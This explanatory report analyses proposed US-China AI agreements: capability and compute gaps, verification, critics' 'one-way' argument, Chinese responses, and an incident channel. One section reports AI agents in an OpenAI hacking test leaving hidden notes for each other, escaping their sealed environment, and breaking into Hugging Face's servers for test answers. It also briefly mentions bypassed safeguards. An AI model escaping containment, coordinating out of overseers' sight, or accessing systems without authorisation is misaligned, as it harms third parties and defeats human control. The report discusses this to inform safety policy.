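# US-China agreements on AI and the claim that they favour the less transparent side

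## The two countries' positions in AI and the ideas needed to judge an agreement

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence are in the United States and China, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold formal talks on its risks. Proposals for what the talks should produce range from a direct line for reporting accidents to limits on development that are checked by inspection. Critics object that any such agreement would restrain only the United States, because it keeps its treaties and is easy to watch, while China could sign and carry on in secret. This objection, called the one-way argument, depends on transparency, meaning how much outsiders can learn about a state's AI work, whether or not the state wants them to. Judging a proposal against the objection requires some facts about how far apart the two countries are in AI, and a few ideas that nuclear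 diplomats worked out decades ago.

### Training runs, chips and open weights

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model does its tasks well. For a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, the run usually uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months.

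Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, achieve 40% of that in practice, and run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days, so a limit on FLOP does not by itself limit the number of chips in a building.

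Compute means chips and processing capacity. Developers need it to train models, run them for customers and try out new methods. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI because talent and data achieve little without it. Chips are also physical goods that few firms can make well, so governments can count and withhold them. The United States withholds them from China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling it advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related access.

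Once a model is trained, its developer decides who gets the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the usual distinction between closed models, whose weights stay private and which customers use through an interface the developer controls, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign testers can examine them without asking the Chinese government. This makes that part of Chinese AI unusually transparent. It may not last, since according to Anthropic, Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

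### Who is ahead, and by how much

American companies are ahead in AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Such a lag is usually measured from the date an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score to the date the Chinese model was released.

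Several testers have done this during 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the summer (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gathers Epoch's own measurements. In the most recent count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

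| Date | Models and field | Lag behind the best public US models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | about 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models of any country, general | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | about 4 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
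| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 93 days | Raschka |

All of these estimates fall within three to eight months. President Donald Trump has claimed a much longer lag, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", in remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave no measurement, and none of the 2026 estimates comes close to his figure, though they all exclude models that companies have built but not released. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, said the lag could grow to up to nine months if new American limits on renting chips abroad and new defences against copying take hold.

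A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do. The British and American institutes jointly tested whether Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

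The gap in compute is far greater. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much total compute as the American firm Nvidia. Anthropic cites the same figure for 2026, with a fall to 2% expected in 2027. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares China with all American firms, some of which design their own chips, and arrives at about 2% for 2026. Individual data centres show a similar gap. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures and public documents to calculate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

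These percentages describe only what China makes. Chinese companies also buy some American chips under licence, rent others in foreign data centres and obtain still others through smugglers. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, if Washington tightened its restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector (which would have around 9% of the American amount).

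Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with relatively little compute. Anthropic credits their talent, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and both it and McGuire campaign for tighter controls, so their explanation deserves some caution. Their compute figures are easier to accept because Epoch AI's researchers independently reached much the same number.

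### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, but eight months behind on the suite CAISI had fixed in advance, which is partly unpublished. DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91% on a well-known public set of science questions, but they scored 44% and 60% on an unpublished programming test. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and also found a larger gap on private tests, where open models trailed by eight to ten months, compared with four to six on public ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate.

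To combine many tests into one number, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ, then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and the strongest American model in the comparison scored 1260. This gap means that the American model's odds of solving any given task are more than ten times V4 Pro's.

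The size of a lag also depends on the date it is counted. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, though the model had not changed. News reports seldom make clear whether they mean the lag at release or the lag today.

Months are a better unit than percentages for judging an agreement, because the gain from cheating and the delay in inspection are both measured in months. A percentage also depends on the scale behind it. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cited a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, which sounds like no gap. In late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one Artificial Analysis index (337 against 368) and 28% below it on another (47 against 65).

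### The dangers both governments have in view

Loss of control means that an AI system does things its operators did not ask for and cannot stop or do not notice in time. Chinese president Xi Jinping warned of it by name in June 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. A month later, it happened on a small scale at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

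*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, run on computers that the company had meant to seal off from the internet. The agents, copies of a model that work through tasks on their own, found a way to leave each other notes in a shared software store, and then a way out to the internet. Many had little hope of solving their tasks, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers, but none of this raised their test scores. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026), citing an outside review, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

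OpenAI understood very little of this while it was happening. One of its teams had noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand what the notes meant. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its agents a day later. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would have gone several days without knowing whether this was an accident or an American attack.

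For METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days in all at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, grants that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He bases this fear on judgement rather than a calculation. He also admits to milder incidents at Anthropic, and argues from all this for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

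The two governments' interests align most closely on preventing AI-assisted bioweapons. McGuire argues that if a terrorist group used a model to develop a biological weapon, the result could be catastrophic for both countries. Open weights make this harder to prevent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

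Cyberattacks are only partly a shared danger, because each government fears criminals and runaway agents but also wants good hacking tools for its own services. In a test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result shows a threat to small, poorly protected organisations but not yet to well-protected ones.

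Military escalation is the least developed of these fears. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Liao conceded that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or widening a war are still lacking.

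### Arms control, confidence-building and verification

Arms control limits what a state may own, build or do. Confidence-building helps two states avoid misreading each other by improving what they know about each other or how quickly they can talk, without limiting their capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an example of each in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, as McGuire recalls. The Hotline Agreement set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A government would have gained almost nothing by ignoring the hotline, but it might have developed a better bomb by testing in secret.

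The same distinction applies to the proposals on AI. An incident channel, through which the two governments would warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, is a confidence-building measure. A ceiling on the size of training runs and an agreed pace of development are both forms of arms control.

Limits need verification, the methods one party uses to check whether another is keeping an agreement. Some methods, such as visits by inspectors, require the other side's help. One party can also monitor the other without its help, using satellites, intelligence or public records. This is unaided monitoring, which treaties call national technical means. Cottier and Bye's study of the data centre in Inner Mongolia is a small civilian example.

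Because no verification system catches every violation, the working standard is timely detection, which means discovering a violation early enough to respond before the violator gains a lasting advantage. For example, both countries might promise to train no model above a certain size, and one might secretly start a run that would put it in the lead after four months. The other would have time to respond if it found evidence in the second month, but not in the sixth. The lag between American and Chinese models gives a first estimate of how much time there is, but it is probably too high because it comes from a period when both countries were developing as fast as they could. Under a size limit, the side that complied would stop advancing, so a cheat would catch up sooner.

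### Timeline of the talks

- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for their first government talks on AI risks.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that a human, never an AI, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and China announces that the two governments will hold talks on AI.
- September 2026: At a summit in Washington the two leaders agree on an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.
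- 10 November 2026: US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlines plans for the dialogue without saying whether the channel is working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree, by Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI.

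## Why critics say an agreement would bind only the open side

Three American papers from 2026 argue that an agreement would bind only the open side. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, appeared a week before the May summit in Beijing. McGuire also wrote before the summit. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) followed in July. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

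The critics differ on how much to reject. R Street welcomes regular talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, and objects only to binding limits. McGuire would accept a dialogue confined to safety, but thinks an effective agreement is not achievable for now. R Street and McGuire would therefore have little reason to object to an incident channel. Dodge and Hochberg go much further and describe international AI governance as "an attack vector" for Beijing.

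The critics' combined case against binding limits is strong. Suppose again that both governments promise to train no model above a certain size. American companies would obey, because courts could punish them and their own employees could expose them. The Chinese Communist Party, which controls the courts, the press and ultimately the companies, could quietly let one laboratory carry on. American intelligence might never find out, since a forbidden training run would look much like permitted work. Every month of American restraint would bring China closer to the lead. Inspectors could reduce the secrecy, but they would also see the methods that keep American companies ahead. And if the United States did catch China cheating, it would probably do no more than protest.

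### The five premises

Critics start from the premise that an open state keeps its agreements while a one-party state can exempt itself. Dodge and Hochberg expect Americans to obey any AI rules "more or less", because treaties are backed by law, and expect party officials to make sure that Chinese companies do not. They cite trade as a precedent, arguing that China gained access to foreign markets where treaties have the force of law, then used state power to stop its partners from enforcing the same terms inside China. American companies also face pressure from their own staff. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a public call for an international effort to pace AI, according to Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a newsletter article that opposes the idea. An American company would struggle to keep a violation secret from employees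 like these.

It is easier to show that China could cheat than that it intends to. Dodge and Hochberg simply assert that it does. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, offers some evidence. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire infers that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with AI, and that it treats such talks as a way to obtain American technology. He also points out that China never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a personal fear of catastrophe.

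This evidence suggests that China would resist accepting limits, but it is much weaker evidence that China would break limits it had accepted. McGuire calls China's arms control record poor but gives no examples. Sending a delegation of diplomats does not prove bad faith either, since R Street criticises Washington for a similar choice, putting the Treasury Secretary in charge of the new talks.

The critics also assume that nobody could detect cheating on an AI agreement. Naval powers could agree to limit warships by tonnage, but R Street finds no equivalent unit for AI, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities. A research programme that violates a treaty would also look the same as one that complies. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts fraudulent emails at noon and helps to design a protein in the evening,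 with no change that an inspector could find. They conclude that computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity are unsuited to ceilings or inspections. The passage cites no research on verification, and according to their footnote, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that contains it.

Their example is about how people use a finished model, but a limit on the size of training runs would apply to chips and data centres, which outsiders can sometimes count or see. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy relies on this, because they want the United States to deny China chips through far stricter export controls. They admit that chips get past the present controls. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access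 to restricted chips through cloud services. An exporter has an easier job than an inspector, because it has to track its own sales, while the inspector has to find chips that are already inside China. But if governments can count chips well enough to embargo them, a treaty could also be based on counting chips.

Critics also assume that a slowdown helps whichever country is behind. Dodge and Hochberg note that China trails in both models and hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. This argument assumes that China would cheat, but a version without cheating is more troubling for supporters of an agreement. If both countries accept the same ceiling, the leader has to stop first, and the follower can keep advancing until it reaches the ceiling too. China could then close the gap while fully complying with the treaty, and even perfect transparency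 would not prevent it.

*Dossier*'s main precedent, the Paris climate agreement, also concerns terms rather than secrecy. *Dossier* says the United States promised steep, immediate cuts, while China promised only that its emissions would stop rising by about 2030. Even if that is right, China's advantage was in its public pledge. American negotiators can refuse such terms, so they are a more manageable problem than hidden cheating.

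Critics also fear that inspections would pass secrets from the leader to the follower. Dodge and Hochberg argue that under earlier treaties, an unscrupulous party could learn more about the regulated weapons than an honest one, and that AI companies' proprietary models make effective verification impossible. They cite Atoms for Peace, a programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg expect a similar result from the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in July 2025.

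Atoms for Peace was meant to spread technology, however, whereas an inspection system would try to avoid spreading it, so the example is a better warning against promises of technical cooperation than against inspection. The worry about inspectors is still reasonable, because an AI company's most valuable secrets are its weights and training methods, which someone can copy without physically removing anything.

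Finally, the critics expect violations to go unpunished. Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew Germany was breaking it but lacked the will to respond. McGuire thinks an effective agreement is impossible until China fears American reprisal. R Street argues that agreements fail in two ways because compliance is hard to verify and a party loses little by defecting. A party may cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention, or leave openly once its partners have reorganised around the limits, as Japan left the Washington naval treaties.

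### What secrecy explains and what it does not

The one-way argument is only partly about transparency. It is also about China being behind in AI and what would happen if China were caught violating an agreement. The table shows what each premise depends on, what would remain of the argument without that premise, and what someone judging a proposal needs to find out.

| Premise | What it depends on | If this premise alone is false | Question about a proposed agreement |
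|---|---|---|---|
| The open state complies and the one-party state exempts itself | Institutions and intentions; transparency in part | China complies too, but may still gain from a slowdown | Has China kept comparable promises? |
| Nobody can see cheating | Transparency | China may cheat anyway if it expects no punishment | What can each side see alone, and what would checks on training runs add? |
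| A slowdown helps whoever is behind | China's position as follower | Cheating still gives China an advantage, but honest compliance does not | Who gains if both comply, and who gains if one cheats? |
| Inspections pass secrets to the follower | Transparency, this time on the American side | Inspection becomes a safer remedy for secrecy | Can inspectors confirm compliance without learning how a model works? |
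| Violations go unpunished | The will and the means to respond | Cheating still pays if nobody detects it | What would the United States do about a violation, and would China expect it? |

If China is willing to cheat, it can succeed either because the United States never notices or because it notices and does nothing. To answer this objection, supporters of a limit on development have to show both that the United States would detect a serious violation in time and that it would respond. Better satellites or inspections would help only with detection.

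A treaty that only one party obeys is a bad bargain even if it doesn't change the size of the lead, so disproving the claim about slowdowns would not be enough to justify an agreement. If China complied honestly, the agreement would bind both countries, and the one-way argument in its strict sense would be wrong. American critics could still object that the terms favoured the country that was behind.

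The fear about inspectors is especially important because it blocks the obvious remedy for secrecy, which is more access. The United States could answer the charge that cheating is invisible by asking to see more in China, but if both sides insist on equal rights, Chinese inspectors would also see more in America.

### The Chinese version of the complaint

Some people who want an agreement share the critics' fear. According to United Daily News's *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, Amodei warned in September that AI could become powerful enough to give China geopolitical dominance if democracies heavily restricted their own AI, expecting China to do the same, and China then stopped complying. He therefore proposed combining pacing with three measures against China: a ban on selling it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and better protection of American model weights. CBS News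 quoted him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to gain room for pacing.

Chinese commentators focused on this combination. The state-run Global Times called the proposal a Cold War script in a commentary republished by Beijing Daily, the city's official newspaper, as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). According to the commentary, Amodei planned to cut off China's supplies first, widen the gap, and only then seek a joint slowdown on American conditions. This summary of the essay is hostile but recognisable. The commentary's claim that safety is a pretext for containment is less convincing.

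Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times and still one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, accepted that Amodei wanted to reduce the danger, but argued in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026) that he also wanted to build a cage for Chinese AI. Because AI is still embedded in geopolitics, Hu reasoned, Washington would use a slowdown for geopolitical ends whatever its proponents intended. A day earlier, in *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了*, Hu (2026) had written that the English word "pacing" can mean that "we" choose the rhythm and everyone else follows. On this view, the United States wants to control the speed of AI development as well as the technology.

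The official response was more guarded. When a Reuters journalist asked about the calls for a slowdown, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). Guo neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, nevertheless told CBS News that the Chinese government had rejected the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. That may well be the government's view, but Guo's answer, given ten days before the Washington summit, left some room for talks.

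The suspicion predates the pacing proposals. In July, *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (Hu Dingkun, 2026), a commentary in the official Science and Technology Daily, accused Washington of using safety to create a technology gap. Hu's evidence was that the US Commerce Department had temporarily barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models in June, and that OpenAI had then released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Dodge and Hochberg attribute the order against Anthropic to a safety concern, because researchers at Amazon had reportedly shown that users could get around the models' safeguards.

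Hu Dingkun also disputes which country is the open one. He contrasts China's open-weight models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which shut out Chinese users. His point is fair for published models, but it does not cover Chinese data centres, military projects or unreleased models, where a government would hide a violation.

### Arms control and transparency as seen by the weaker side

The reaction to pacing reflects a broader Chinese view of arms control. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions in arms talks with the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. This is a second-hand account by a critic of China, but it fits the public record. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* observes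 that all three of the Chinese government's white papers on arms control reject "hegemonism", the domination of others by a great power, and treat the United Nations system as the legitimate place for arms control.

Opinion in China varies. Wu Riqiang, a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he argues that the American-Soviet negotiations showed the value of regular dialogue and transparency about military modernisation, and proposes that Beijing learn from them in developing its own approach.

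Transparency is nonetheless risky for a weaker power. A state with few missiles protects them partly by hiding them, since an enemy that knew the number and location of every one could plan to destroy them all. China's latest arms control white paper, published in November 2025, disappointed readers who hoped for details of its nuclear arsenal. Rust (2025) comments in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* that such openness was never likely.

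Similar reasoning applies to AI. If China declared all its advanced chips, the United States could work out which ones were smuggled and close the routes they came through. Hu Xijin mentions two other reasons for caution, though he does not link them to inspections. By his account, the deputy director of the CIA had just called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage, and a think-tank report by a former White House official had discussed preventive military strikes on Chinese data centres. A government that took these remarks seriously would hesitate to tell American inspectors where its chips are.

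Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks the day after Amodei's appeared. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports that the essay lists six dangers, including spying by foreign intelligence agencies and the use of export restrictions and closed models to hold other countries back. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interpreted the essay to mean that China would not trade control of its data or its political security for an international safety agreement. If Gao is right, it will be hard to get China to agree to intrusive inspections, even where they would protect it from American cheating.

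Some people outside official circles also distrust the American companies. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote a widely shared blog post, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expects AI to take over his speciality within a year, but keeps working because other companies would build the same systems without him. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply.

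### Whether both complaints can be true

In mid-September, the Global Times called the proposal to slow AI development a plan to hold China back. A day later, President Trump called the campaign for it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Both fears can be justified because they assume different behaviour by China. Suppose an agreement bars each country from exceeding its largest training run so far. If China complies, it stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts, which is the Chinese complaint. Americans fear that China would secretly exceed its limit and catch up while the United States stands still. The Chinese complaint also makes such cheating more likely, because a government that sees a rule as a way to keep it behind has an extra motive to break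 it.

The two complaints conflict if both countries comply, because an agreement cannot both preserve the American lead and let China close it. Whether a slowdown helps the leader or the follower depends partly on the agreement's terms. Limits that freeze each country at its present level favour the United States, while a common ceiling well above China's present level gives China room to catch up. Export controls also matter, because a country without enough chips may never reach the ceiling.

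Both countries can lose something under the same agreement. For example, inspections could expose both American training methods and Chinese chip stocks. Each government could then truthfully complain about what it had given away, but the agreement might still be worth having for both if it prevented a disaster that neither could prevent alone.

Chinese analysts are open to some forms of cooperation. In *中国AI威胁论* (2026), Xie Hui of the China Institute of International Studies asks whether a technology's risk depends on how people use it or on who owns it, and wants the leading AI powers to discuss military uses under rules that apply equally to all. In *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* (2026), Li Yan, who works at another Chinese think tank, calls for restraint within competition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or grand agreement might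 be the wrong way to engage the Chinese government, but that the two countries could cooperate on many smaller things.

An incident channel largely avoids both complaints, because it sets no limit that China could secretly exceed and does not freeze any American lead. It still depends on transparency, though, because a useful warning about a runaway agent has to include some information about what the agent can do and which systems it has reached, and either government may prefer to withhold that.

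## Choosing a measure, from incident alerts to limits on development

A government that kept its word while the other cheated would lose far more under a pause in AI development than under an incident channel. The one-way argument is about that situation, so it makes sense to sort the proposals by how much the complying side would lose. That loss should be measured against what the complying side would have done without an agreement, because a government that promises something it already intended to do loses nothing when the other government breaks the same promise.

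From the American point of view, the main proposals run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Measure | What the United States would lose if only it complied | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | Joint declaration, 2024 |
| Incident channel | Some details of its own accidents | Agreed in September, no public operating rules |
| Exchange of testing methods | Knowledge that could help China build better models | Planned |
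| Humans involved in major military operations | Perhaps some speed | Oral understanding, November |
| Ban on AI help with bioweapons | Some legitimate uses in biology | Proposal |
| Testing before release | Days or weeks per model | Proposal, though both countries already do some at home |
| Declared training runs | Advance notice of its plans | Proposal |
| Speed limit on AI-led AI research | Up to two or three months per generation of models | Proposal |
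| Pause | Up to a month of its lead for every month of the pause | Proposal, which the US Treasury Secretary has dismissed |

Chinese officials might put some of these measures in a different order. Declaring training runs would probably be a bigger concession for China, for instance, because a list of its large runs would help outsiders work out how many chips it has. A measure that requires only a small concession can also be useless. If American models refuse to help with bioweapons and Chinese ones do not, American companies lose little, but a terrorist can use a Chinese model.

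### How the incident channel would work

The two governments have published very little about the channel. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes only a few sentences on AI. One of them, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same promise in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but wrote "AI" instead of "SI".

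The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents count or what each side must share. It also did not name the agencies that would run the channel, according to the news site Arab48. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned two risks under discussion, rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, and these suggest what the channel is for.

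A government can only warn another about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would therefore first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to pass a law on such reporting. China may find it easier to require reports because its regulators already run a mandatory system for registering and testing models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes this system in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

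The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. One trigger Triolo suggests is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the incident would have met Triolo's threshold from the start but might never have met Chan's, since the damage was minimal. Triolo's threshold would produce many more messages, but it seems better suited to preventing misunderstandings, because a government is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack before anyone knows how much harm it has done.

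Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff to understand the messages, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Even OpenAI's employees failed to understand the notes its agents were leaving each other, and a diplomat would not do better. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants warnings about the gravest incidents, such as one affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons, to reach both leaders quickly.

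The channel also needs rules to protect sensitive information, and Triolo thinks its survival will depend on them. Suppose an American company's agents get into a Chinese bank's servers. The company stops them and reports to the American staff, who decide within hours that the case meets the threshold. They tell their Chinese counterparts which servers the agents reached and when, how to recognise the agents' traffic, and whether any are still running. None of this reveals how the company trained its model. But the bank will also want to know which software flaw let the agents in, and American intelligence might prefer to keep that flaw secret for its own use. The two governments could agree in advance that a warning must contain enough for the victim to stop the intrusion, and let the sender decide what else to share.

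If the United States sent such warnings and China never did, China would learn a little about what American agents can do and how well American companies control them. That would be a real but small disadvantage for the United States, which would still have reduced the chance that China mistook an accident for an attack. A dishonest government could also attack on purpose and then report an accident, so the recipient should treat a message as one piece of evidence and keep investigating.

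### Whether anyone will answer

Washington and Moscow set up a teletype hotline in 1963, and operators at both ends tested it every hour. American and Soviet leaders first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War in 1967, to avoid misreading each other's naval movements in the Mediterranean.

The United States and China have had less success. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for an "AI red phone", concedes that the two countries have a mixed history with such lines. In August 2022, China cancelled several military contacts in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the US defence secretary's request for a call with the Chinese defence minister. The obstacle in both cases was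 political, not technical. China withheld contact when relations were bad, which is when a hotline is most useful.

At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese readout reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A memorandum can't ensure that either side will answer a call. The AI channel may have better prospects if technical staff use it routinely for small incidents, because a message about stray software does not require a minister to decide whether to speak to the Americans that day. A written warning is also useful even if nobody replies.

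### When a safety test helps a rival

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A one-sided exchange would put the country sharing its practices at a greater disadvantage than the incident channel would, because some knowledge about safety is also knowledge about how to build better models.

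Developers can also use a test to train a model. If a computer can grade the answers, a developer can let its model attempt the tasks many thousands of times and adjust the weights after each success. A model trained this way on a good set of hacking problems would learn to hack. Methods for making models behave can also make them better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer, owes much to safety research and helped turn raw language models into useful chatbots.

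Sheehan accepts that the line between safety and capability is fine, and proposes judging each technique by how much it adds to each. If a method would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure safety in percentages like that, but the principle is sensible. An unsafe Chinese model could harm Americans, so the United States benefits from safer Chinese models even if China gives nothing in return.

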